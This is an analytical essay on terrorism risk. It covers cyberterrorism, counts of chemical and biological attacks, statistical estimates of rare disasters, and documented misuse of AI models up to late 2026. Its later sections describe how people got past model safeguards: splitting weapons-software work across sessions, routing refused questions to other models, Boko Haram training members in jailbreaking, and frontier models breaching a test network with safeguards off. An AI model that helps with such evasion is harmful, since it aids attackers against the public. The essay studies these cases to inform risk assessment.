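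Predictions of cyberterrorism date back to at least 1991, when the US National Academy of Sciences warned that a terrorist might soon do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the US defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains or contaminate a city's water. USIP's *Cyberterrorism* had by then pointed out that nobody had recorded a real case. Terrorist groups have since defaced websites, taken over social media accounts and published personal details, but none is known to have killed anyone through a computer attack alone.

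In *Against Cyberterrorism*, Conway (2011) gave three reasons why terrorists were unlikely to carry out cyberattacks. The first was that they lacked the skills. In a sample of 404 members of violent Islamist groups, only 8 were known to have trained in computing, and a group that hired outsiders would risk infiltration. The second was that a cyberattack would bring less publicity, because a power cut does not produce pictures like those of 11 September 2001. The third was that the public might take a cyberattack for an accident. Conway argued that if terrorists had caused the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, it would have been a spectacular failure for them, because nobody took it for an attack.

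Seven years later Conway took the other side in a published debate. In *Is Cyberterrorism a Real Threat?*, she accepted that no major attack had happened but thought one had become more likely. Criminals were selling hacking services online, and billions of poorly protected devices, including cars and medical implants, were being connected to the internet. The Islamic State had also recruited Junaid Hussain, a British hacker with a criminal record. After an American drone strike killed him in 2015, the group replaced him, and another strike killed his successor that December. Conway's opponent, Myriam Dunn Cavelty, called cyberterrorism a "narrated catastrophe", a disaster that exists mainly in stories (Conway and Dunn Cavelty, *YES*).

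Lack of drama is the weakest of these explanations today. The Colonial Pipeline attack produced days of television pictures of queues and empty petrol pumps, though the attackers were not trying to frighten the public. Attackers can also make sure that their work is not mistaken for an accident, since ransomware gangs routinely prove that they were responsible.

A better explanation is that the physical effects of an attack are uncertain. After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by working the switches at substations by hand. In 2017 hackers got into the system meant to prevent explosions and poisonous gas leaks at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They set off a shutdown by mistake, and the investigation that followed exposed them. People could have died if the hackers had succeeded, but even a well-resourced team, which the American government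 later linked to a Russian state institute, could not control what happened. For a terrorist who wants to kill people on a particular day, driving a truck into a crowd is much more reliable.

Profit explains why skilled criminals choose extortion over destruction. Someone who can break into a hospital's network can earn a great deal by locking its files and nothing by destroying them. Profit explains less about committed terrorists, who give up money and often their lives for a cause. Lack of skill and the availability of easier weapons probably mattered more for them. Computer attacks are extremely common and often succeed, so the small factor in the risk formula has been the number of people each one kills.

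### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

Hackers were already experimenting with language models in 2025. That July, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported that a Russian state group had deployed malware that used an open-weight Chinese model to write its commands. A researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* called the malware "fairly primitive", because people still made all the decisions.

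By the autumn of 2026 attackers were handing much more of the work to AI. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers used autonomous tools made for testing a company's own security, including two free ones called Artex and Cairn. These tools look for systems exposed to the internet and try weak passwords and other simple methods to get in. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weaknesses as before, but faster. They ran the tools on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers, as Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports, and some victims lost services or had their systems breached.

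The FBI reported similar findings in a November advisory, described in Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*. The FBI said that criminals and state-backed hackers had been using Artex since at least August, and that the tool could cut the time between choosing a target and gaining privileged access to under three hours. One attack on a South Korean financial institution reportedly exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October.

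The FBI's warning followed break-ins at an unclassified CIA system, an FBI database and the Department of Agriculture. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that American officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China, which denied it. In Britain, an AI-powered hack took down some of the Department for Work and Pensions' online services for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

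It is too early to say how much extra harm AI has caused. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 incidents as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it classed nearly half of the 429 incidents it handled as nationally significant. Serious incidents therefore seem to have fallen by more than half, unless the NCSC changed how it classifies them, but the count ends just before the rise the NCSC reported in November.

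The motives look familiar, with most attacks whose purpose is known carried out for money or state advantage. Both kinds often involve data theft. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran led to more attacks for state advantage. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) describes a sharp rise in Iran-backed attacks. It also mentions reports that hackers linked to Iran had affected American water systems, on which the FBI would not comment. No known AI-assisted campaign has aimed at destruction for its own sake, but some attackers' motives are still unknown, and a few months is a short time to look for something rare.

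### What models can do in tests

The best models can do far more in tests than attackers are known to have done with AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier network, which AISI had built with a route through it. It failed on a network modelled on industrial control systems, though AISI noted that it got stuck on the ordinary computers rather than the industrial part. A later version completed both networks.

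AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with no planted route, and expected it to hold out for a long time. In results published on 1 December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost and time of a GPT-6.2 Astra run as $168 and 15.4 hours. Given only a goal, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. Criminals using Artex, by contrast, have mostly been guessing passwords.

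The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's view that a real attacker would still have to get in and then avoid or outpace the defenders. An NCSC official also cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

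Those are good reasons not to treat the test as a forecast of what criminals will do next month, but they are less reassuring over a longer period, because the test measured what the models could do without human help, and AISI thinks their real abilities probably exceed what it saw. The test also did not measure whether a model could cause physical damage, and taking over an office network does not solve the problem that stopped the hackers in Saudi Arabia.

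Developers can monitor who uses GPT-6.2 Astra, but they cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models at hacking, and the gap later narrowed. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that in 2027 open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to those shown in the Zero Energy test. People who want to cause damage for its own sake could then use them without the programming skill that Chen needed in 1998.

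## How often attacks happen and what the counts can prove

Computer attacks are too common to list in full, but attacks with poisons, germs and radioactive material are rare enough that researchers at the University of Maryland have tried to list them all. Their database of CBRN events by non-state actors covers 1990 to June 2024 and is probably the most thorough public count. Binder (2025) summarises it in *Foundational Datasets*.

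*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts an event only if it meets three conditions. The act must have been intentional. It must have involved violence, including damage to property, or a plan or threat of violence. The person or group must also have acted independently of any state, though a group that gets training or materials from a government still qualifies if the government does not direct its operations. The paper uses only public sources and leaves out purely criminal cases.

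The database holds 593 events. In 284, somebody carried out or attempted an attack, and in the other 309 the police stopped the plot or the plotters gave it up. The agents themselves killed at least 546 people, about 16 a year and fewer than two per attack. That total is less than a fifth of the number the hijackers killed on 11 September 2001.

Only 65 of the 284 attacks definitely killed anyone with the agent. Binder gives this as 31.3 per cent, but 65 out of 284 is 22.9 per cent. Excluding the 28 attacks with an unknown number of deaths raises the share to about 25 per cent. The total for injuries, at least 5,845, also looks odd, because Japan's government counted more than 5,800 injured in the Tokyo subway attack alone. The database presumably uses a much lower figure for Tokyo.

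| Motive | Events | Share of events | Attacks or attempts | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamist | 199 | 33.6% | 70 | 24.6% |
| Ethnonationalist | 126 | 21.2% | 56 | 19.7% |
| Cult | 44 | 7.4% | 27 | 9.5% |
| Possibly criminal | 43 | 7.3% | 12 | 4.2% |
| Left-wing | 41 | 6.9% | 28 | 9.9% |
| Anti-abortion | 22 | 3.7% | 22 | 7.7% |
| Right-wing | 22 | 3.7% | 2 | 0.7% |
| Other | 36 | 6.1% | 22 | 7.7% |
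| Unknown | 60 | 10.1% | 45 | 15.8% |

An "attack" here can be very minor. Of the events that Tin and colleagues analysed, 26 involved butyric acid, a foul-smelling liquid that activists have used against abortion clinics, and four involved sewage.

About 77 per cent of the events involved a chemical agent and 22 per cent a biological one, with some involving both. Ten per cent involved radioactive material, and 3 per cent were attempts to get nuclear material. Chemicals had an even larger share of the attacks, at 83.5 per cent, while only 28 attacks (9.9 per cent) used a biological agent. About half of the biological events involved toxins such as ricin, which are poisons made by living things and cannot spread from one person to another. The database has no biological attack or attempt since 2011 that used anything other than a toxin.

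Events became more frequent in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. No year after 2017 had more than ten. Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State account for most of the peaks, and at least 122 of the attacks (43 per cent) took place amid an insurgency. Since 2021 every recorded attack has been in Ukraine or Russia. Because a few groups and wars produce so much of the worldwide average, it is a poor base rate for a country at peace.

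### Why the totals differ

Tin and colleagues counted 980 deaths in 565 events between 1990 and 2020, using an earlier version of the same database. Their list has fewer events than Binder's but 434 more deaths, probably because they added up total fatalities, whereas Binder counts only people killed by the chemical, germ or radioactive material. When al-Qaeda in Iraq blew up trucks carrying chlorine, for example, the explosions caused nearly all the deaths. The researchers may also have corrected individual cases between versions. The lower figure is the better guide to how dangerous the agents have been.

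The Global Terrorism Database, which the Maryland researchers' university also hosts, uses different rules and goes back to 1970. Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*, found 353 chemical attacks in it. That is about seven a year, roughly the same rate as in the Maryland CBRN database. Some of this agreement may be luck, since about one in seven of the 353 used acid, and the two databases may not treat acid attacks alike.

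The two databases differ more on the trend. Chemical attacks in the Global Terrorism Database rose from 1970 to 2015, reached 32 in 2016 and then fell to three to five a year in 2020 and 2021. The CBRN database starts later and includes plots, which may be why its decline seems to begin around 2000. The fall after 2016 or 2017 is a much safer finding because it appears in both.

The frequency of biological attacks is harder to estimate because there are so few. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites a count of 33 biological attacks by terrorists between 1970 and 2019. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found estimates of biological crime and terrorism that ranged from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year.

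### What the counts miss

Leaving out ordinary crime, which would also exclude someone like Kehoe, matters a great deal for a question about destruction for its own sake. The Maryland team keeps a separate list of 541 people who used or sought CBRN weapons. Twelve of them, acting alone, each killed at least five people, and together they killed 203. Binder reports that all twelve had criminal rather than ideological motives, and that only one was known to have an advanced education. The team has also begun a list of criminal events, most from 2014 to 2023. The 71 cases on it caused at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. Some of these attackers poisoned members of the public to harm an employer or a business rival.

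The counts deliberately exclude state programmes such as the Soviet Union's, and they unintentionally miss failed plots. Gill (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, points out that governments sometimes have reasons not to report the attacks they prevent. The Maryland database does include 32 plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, and in 12 of them the same people went on to plan a conventional attack. In 2017 an Islamic State cell in Sydney gave up a chemical plot and tried to put a bomb on an airliner. When that failed, they went back to the chemical plot, and the police stopped it. Nobody knows how many other bombers considered poison first. If many did, the small number of chemical attacks is evidence that the weapons are difficult to make or use, but it is little evidence of how many people want to kill.

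An outbreak may also be deliberate without anyone realising. Officials took a year to learn that the Rajneesh poisoning in Oregon was deliberate. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention an anthrax epidemic with more than 17,000 human cases that some people allege was unnatural, though nobody has confirmed the allegation.

Hoaxes inflate the counts of attacks. One list that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used has 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, but only the anthrax letters killed anyone. They note that such lists include many threats and hoaxes.

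Some countries also report far more than others. The United States accounts for 21 per cent of the events in the Maryland database and 35 per cent of the named attackers. Binder thinks the higher figure for attackers mostly reflects how open American courts are. China reported 24 events in 35 years, and a single group was responsible for 22 of them, all in 1998.

Large attacks are much less likely to go unrecorded than small ones (Schoenberg, 2013), so a count of mass killings is more trustworthy than a count of plots. The main exception is a deliberately caused epidemic that looks natural.

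### What a count of zero allows

No biological attack is known to have killed more than 1,000 people in the 35 years from 1990 to 2024. Medical researchers also have to estimate a risk from a count of zero when a drug trial finds no case of a feared side effect, and they use a shortcut called the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* states that if none of *n* patients suffers the effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/*n*.

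The rule is easy to derive. If the chance of an attack in any year is *p*, the chance of none in 35 years is (1 − *p*)³⁵. We then look for the value of *p* at which an empty record would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

**(1 − *p*)³⁵ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.082**

The shortcut gives almost the same answer, 3/35, or about 0.086. The record is therefore consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 8 per cent.

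This is an upper limit, not an estimate. The true chance could be a hundredth of that, or practically zero, and the record would look the same.

| True chance per year | Chance of an empty record over 35 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 2% | 49% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 8.2% | 5% |

The same 8 per cent limit applies to any event that did not happen in those 35 years, even if it is physically impossible. To get a lower figure, we need other evidence, such as how many groups tried and how far they got. It would be a mistake to multiply 8 per cent by a death toll and call the result the expected harm. It would be just as wrong to say that 35 years without an event show the danger to be negligible, because lowering the limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 such years.

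A longer record would help only if conditions had stayed the same. Going back to 1940 would add Japan's germ attacks in China, and the count would probably no longer be zero. The calculation also assumes that the chance of an attack is the same every year. If the weapons have recently become easier to make, data from the early 1990s are of little use for estimating next year's risk, and the real limit is higher.

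### How one attack can outweigh the rest

The rule of three is based only on the absence of attacks. Another approach is to estimate the chance of a huge attack from the sizes of smaller ones. Death tolls in terrorist attacks are heavy-tailed, so an attack ten or a hundred times worse than a typical one is rare but plausible.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks around the world between 1968 and 2007. To test whether the 11 September attack was an outlier, they removed it from the data, fitted curves to the remaining attacks and used those curves to estimate the probability of at least one attack that large. They measured its size by the 2,749 deaths in New York. The next largest attack in the data, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

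One of their curves was a power law, in which the number of attacks falls by a fixed factor each time the death toll rises by a fixed factor. They estimated its exponent at about 2.4 for attacks that killed ten or more. To get the share of those attacks that kill at least *x* people, we subtract one from the exponent:

**share killing at least *x* = (*x*/10)^(−1.4)**

By this formula about one in 25 of the attacks that kill ten people would kill 100, and about one in 630 would kill 1,000. A simple version of the estimate takes three steps, starting from the 994 attacks that killed ten or more:

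1. The share that would kill at least 2,749 is 274.9^(−1.4), or about 0.000385. That is one attack in 2,600.
2. The chance that none of the 994 attacks is that large is (1 − 0.000385)^994, or about 68 per cent.
3. The chance of at least one is therefore about 32 per cent.

The full method allows for uncertainty by refitting the curves to thousands of random resamplings of the data. The power law then gave a probability of 30 or 35 per cent, depending on how Clauset and Woodard chose the point where the tail begins. Two other curves that fitted about equally well gave 19 and 11 per cent. Clauset and Woodard therefore reported a range of 11 to 35 per cent for the 40 years and concluded that 11 September was not a statistical outlier.

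They also put the chance of an attack that large at 37 per cent for explosives and 2.3 per cent for chemical and biological weapons together, with a range from zero to 8.5 for the latter. The second figure is low because chemical and biological attacks of every size were rare. But the data contain no large epidemic started by terrorists, so the figure reflects weapons whose harm is limited by the amount released.

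### What other statisticians objected to

The journal printed six comments with the article, including Gill's and Schoenberg's. The most damaging came from Reich and Porter (2013), who fitted a more flexible curve. The estimated chance of an attack the size of 11 September was 9 per cent when they used all attacks with more than 10 deaths. It fell to 1 per cent when they used only those with more than 50 deaths, and to close to zero with only those above 100. Their counts match the power law well up to 100 deaths, since 33 of the 853 attacks with more than 10 deaths killed more than 100, or one in 26. The dispute is about larger attacks, for which there is little data.

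Reich and Porter also asked whether hundreds of ordinary attacks are comparable to 11 September. Similarly, studying thunderstorms is a doubtful way to predict the heaviest rain in the southern United States, because most of it comes from tropical storms.

Mohler (2013) looked at explosives alone and found that the power law fitted the 40 or 50 deadliest bombings badly. When he let the curve bend at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September fell from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent. He also calculated that, with an exponent of 2.4, there is a 1 per cent chance that the worst attack in such a record kills more than about 37,000 people, and he doubted that guns or knives could do that. Schoenberg suggested a different curve, similar to one seen in some earthquake data, that makes very deadly attacks less likely and might make 11 September an outlier.

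Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) questioned the method's margins of error by testing it on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. A 90 per cent interval should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. It roughly did in four of their six set-ups, but in the other two it did so only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. Gill doubted that terrorism from 1968 to 2007 was a single process, because it had declined in Western Europe and appeared in places where it had been almost unknown.

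White (2013) used assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the difficulty. None had occurred by 1864, so a forecaster relying on the record would have expected none in the next 40 years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 would have expected about five in the rest of the twentieth century, but there was one.

Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* (2013) conceded that statisticians have no settled way to choose between curves that disagree like this. Raising the threshold also shrinks the sample, and a flexible curve fitted to 33 attacks can follow chance features of the data. Clauset and Woodard argued that a simple curve gives some protection against this. They also preferred the power law because it was the only one with a published mechanism that could explain the pattern in terrorism, though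 researchers still disagree about which mechanism is right.

The reply makes a fair point about the very high thresholds, but the range of 11 to 35 per cent is still too narrow. Reasonable choices give answers from nearly zero to about a half, and the same method applied to the Global Terrorism Database gave 53 per cent. If Reich and Porter are right that the largest attacks have different causes, that is hardly comforting, because we could then learn very little about them from a count of ordinary attacks.

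Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as 11 September between 2012 and 2021. It was 19 to 46 per cent if attacks continued at their 2007 rate, 4 to 12 per cent with a fifth as many attacks, and 64 to 94 per cent with five times as many. Whether such an attack occurred depends partly on what counts as a single attack, which Schoenberg had warned can be very subjective. In August 2014 the Islamic State killed thousands of Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq, in many places over several days. The massacres might qualify if counted as one attack, but not if each village is counted separately.

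### Disasters that would leave nobody to count

Millett and Snyder-Beattie extended this method to human extinction. They started with an earlier estimate that a chemical or biological attack becomes about three times less likely each time the death toll rises tenfold. If that trend holds up to five billion deaths, about one attack in 70,000 would kill that many people. They assumed that one attack happens each year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which makes the yearly risk about one in 700,000.

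They rightly call this extrapolation naive and treat it as no more than a rough guess. It extends from attacks that killed at most a few hundred people to one that kills most of humanity. It also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, although most of the biological incidents on their lists killed nobody.

The historical record cannot settle how likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to record one. Suppose 1,000 worlds each face a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year, and another 1,000 face none. After 35 years, about 703 of the dangerous worlds survive, along with all the safe ones. People in every surviving world, dangerous or safe, look back on a history without extinction.

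Philosophers disagree about what those people should conclude. On one view, they learn nothing from their clean record, because anyone alive to check would have found one. On another, their survival is some evidence of safety, because 1,000 of the 1,703 surviving worlds are safe. Someone who began with even odds should then put the chance of living in a safe world at 59 per cent. The disagreement is about whether people can treat being alive as something they might not have observed. The rule of three assumes they can, so that question has to be settled before the rule can be applied to extinction.

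The problem nearly disappears for smaller disasters. A biological attack that killed ten million people would leave more than 99 per cent of humanity alive to record it, so the 8 per cent limit for attacks with over 1,000 deaths needs almost no correction. The count would be slightly too low if some large attacks led to human extinction, because no one would be left to record those. If one large attack in a hundred ended that way, survivors would on average see 1 per cent fewer large attacks than the true rate implies, a much smaller error than the gaps left by secret programmes and unreported plots.

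The distortion is serious only for disasters that would probably kill everyone or destroy all the records. For those disasters, failed attempts such as RISE's are better evidence than the lack of a successful one, because people survive the failures and can describe them.

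## What people have used AI models to do

The databases of attacks contain little about AI, since the Maryland list ends in June 2024. AI companies are now another source of evidence because they can read much of what their users type. They may notice a plan that the user later drops.

Several AI companies publish some of what they find about misuse of their models. Google's threat researchers reported in January 2025 that state-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, mostly for routine work such as research, coding and translation. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that October that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive accounts since February 2024. It listed scams, hacking, covert influence operations and efforts by authoritarian governments to control their people, but not mass killing.

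Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives much more detail. It covers misuse of the company's Claude models from December 2025 to August 2026 by users including criminals, suspected state-backed groups, spyware sellers, propaganda institutions and people with political causes.

### Profit and state advantage

A Chinese app studio used Claude to run a network of more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented characters in chats with at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the service as fully human, and it hired about one real person for every three characters to make video calls, which Claude could not do. Claude's instructions resembled those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud.

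Governments and their contractors mostly used AI models to watch people. A consultant who was probably based in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The system could produce a dossier on any phone number without a court order, although Malian law requires one for some of those records. Two units linked to Iranian security agencies built tools to identify their own citizens, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. The people using three other accounts worked for Iranian state propaganda institutions and made posts look as if they came from independent news sources, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

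Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented that Malian security services detained and abducted opposition figures. A system that makes such people easier to find could lead to deaths, even though a count of attacks would not include its use.

Most of the misuse that AI companies have published involves fraud, hacking, propaganda or state aims, but their reports don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, and it warns that they are not typical. Given those criteria, it would probably have included a plot to commit mass murder if it had found one, though it might have withheld the case while the police investigated. Its report describes eleven cases involving conventional weapons or biology, with no evidence in any of them that the user wanted mass death for its own sake.

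Each company also sees only its own users, and sometimes only part of what they do. The Malian system runs on other models inside the country, so closing the consultant's account did not shut it down. The dating-app studio used several companies' models for different jobs. Companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models after downloading them.

AI companies also decide whether to tell the police about a user. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* reports that OpenAI staff flagged a user whose conversations with ChatGPT suggested possible violence. The company banned the account but did not alert the police. Months later, the user allegedly killed eight people and injured at least 25 in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. The ban shows that staff were worried about the user, but not that ChatGPT helped with the attack.

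### Missile software from Yemen

Six of Anthropic's cases involved conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. It used Claude instead of human software engineers to write the programs that steer a missile. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code.

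Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The engineers hid what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed it. They test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed, because within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but by then they had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

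Anthropic did not name the group. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. If so, AI did not give a new group the ability to build missiles, because the Houthis had been firing long-range missiles at Israel since 2023. Anthropic likewise observes that the people who used Claude to write weapons software already had the hardware and the expertise.

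The other projects also served war aims. A researcher in China built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A small team of Russian freelancers designed a swarm of exploding drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. The team trained the swarm on combat footage from Ukraine. Anthropic could not confirm the team's claim that it had Russian government funding.

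### Five research projects

Intent is much harder to judge in Anthropic's five biology cases. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries because it does not claim that they meant harm.

Three of the projects involved viruses. In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that would help chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to work at a military research institute. Their request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from places where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform, but its operator was back within days and adapted it so that questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' models instead.

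Another scientist spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters restricted this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which the company estimated gave mostly clerical help. The remaining virus project was about how viruses in the family that includes smallpox disable immune defences. Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, drafted the entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this request because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

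Two projects dealt with venoms and toxins. In one, a scientist was looking for new painkillers, but the collection of molecules also included some that act on the same targets as paralysing poisons. In the other, a scientist redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to be vague in progress reports about which toxins they were.

All five projects could have been legitimate. Health officials who know which changes let bird flu spread among mammals can recognise a dangerous strain early, and the same knowledge would help someone make one. The scientists' secrecy is weaker evidence of guilt than it seems, because Anthropic blocks access from their regions, and even a vaccine researcher there would have to hide to use Claude. Their progress reports might have been vague to conceal a weapon or to protect unpublished results.

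Scientists in a weapons programme may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Someone who openly asks an AI model for help with a weapon is probably an amateur, so the most capable people are the hardest to identify from their questions.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The chikungunya project is the most worrying of the five cases because of the military institute, but armies also study dangerous germs for defence, as the American army does at the institute where Bruce Ivins worked. If any of the five was a weapons project, it probably served a state, so it would count as a use for advantage.

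People can also cause harm by accident. A virus that a scientist makes more contagious for a good reason could still escape from the laboratory, as anthrax did at Sverdlovsk.

### Attackers who asked a chatbot

Police and researchers know more about the aims of violent extremists, who usually announce them. In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*. In it, Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova report at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 in which extremists used AI to prepare violence. That is about one every two months, not counting the much more common use of AI for propaganda.

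Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit whose count also covers other regions, found 30 cases of AI assistance with a combined death toll of more than 70, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The deaths occurred in attacks where AI played some part, possibly a small one, so AI did not necessarily cause them.

Both counts depend on what investigators disclose. In late August 2026, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack. They alleged that AI had been used in the planning but had released few details by the time the ICCT review appeared. The number of such cases will also rise simply because more people use chatbots, much as earlier plotters came to use search engines.

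Guy Bartkus, the attacker with the most destructive beliefs, set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025. The bomb killed him and injured four others. He believed that it was wrong to bring people into the world without their consent and that life should end. With these beliefs, he came close to wanting destruction for its own sake, but he chose a target that symbolized creating life rather than one where he could kill the most people.

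The FBI cited records of Bartkus asking an AI chat program about explosives. This is good evidence that he consulted AI, but it does not establish that the answers made his bomb work or increased its power. He may also have had human help. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park of supplying him with chemicals for the bomb, but Park died in custody before a trial, so no court tested their account.

A much deadlier case came that November, when a car bomb near the Red Fort in Delhi killed at least a dozen people. Tech Against Terrorism reports that the "in-house engineer" of a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device. If that is right, it is hard to say what ChatGPT added to the videos, and jihadist groups had been building car bombs for decades without AI.

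The same month, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested the doctor mentioned earlier, whom they linked to the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan. He had castor bean mash, which suggests he wanted to make ricin but is not evidence that AI helped him. Even a record of him asking a chatbot about ricin would not show that he needed its help, since Kamel Bourgass tried to make ricin in Britain two decades earlier without one.

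Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told the German broadcaster DW that members of terrorist groups in war zones used to coach lone attackers over social media, and that some attackers now get this support from chatbots. An attacker can use a chatbot at any hour without having to recruit anyone. But unless the attacker runs the model privately, a company may have a record of the conversation, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge case.

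### Boko Haram

The best evidence of AI use by an organised armed group comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a terrorism researcher at Cambridge University, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist movement Boko Haram and published the results in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises what they told her. Both of the movement's rival factions had set up special units to query ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. Commanders sent these units questions about explosives, captured weapons and tactics, and the units sent back the answers.

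Foreign jihadists taught selected commanders to use AI tools in sessions between 2023 and 2025. The lessons included jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters reportedly attended one session. If an account was blocked, trained members switched to another.

The former members believed that AI had made them better fighters. One recalled that the group once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, and said it had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense. When government forces dug trenches around their bases to stop motorcycle attacks, a chatbot suggested a way to deal with the trenches, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*.

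It is reasonably well established that Boko Haram used AI for more than propaganda. Members of two rival factions, trained through different contacts, gave similar accounts. The details are less certain. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* notes that the 93-page study contains no platform records or forensic evidence, and that Juelich could not independently confirm several claims. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the tools, so some interviewees may have been repeating what they had heard.

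Juelich recorded what former members thought and did not measure whether the group's attacks improved, so the effect on its violence is not established. She does not claim that AI made possible any attack that could not have happened without it. The insurgency has killed more than 35,000 people over 17 years, and for most of that time chatbots did not exist.

Boko Haram's known use of AI fits the older pattern of groups choosing dependable weapons and trying to use them better. Its violence was a means of winning a war. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as writing that AI use "remains conventional", but that some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. This is a warning sign, because if the group returns to that idea, it will already have staff trained to get answers out of AI models.

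### Would any attack have failed without AI?

As of early December 2026, there is no known case of a violent attack that succeeded only because of AI. American government auditors showed that AI help is available by obtaining workable attack plans from four popular chatbots in a test, described in GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, responded that a major attack planned and carried out with AI was a question of "when — not if", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

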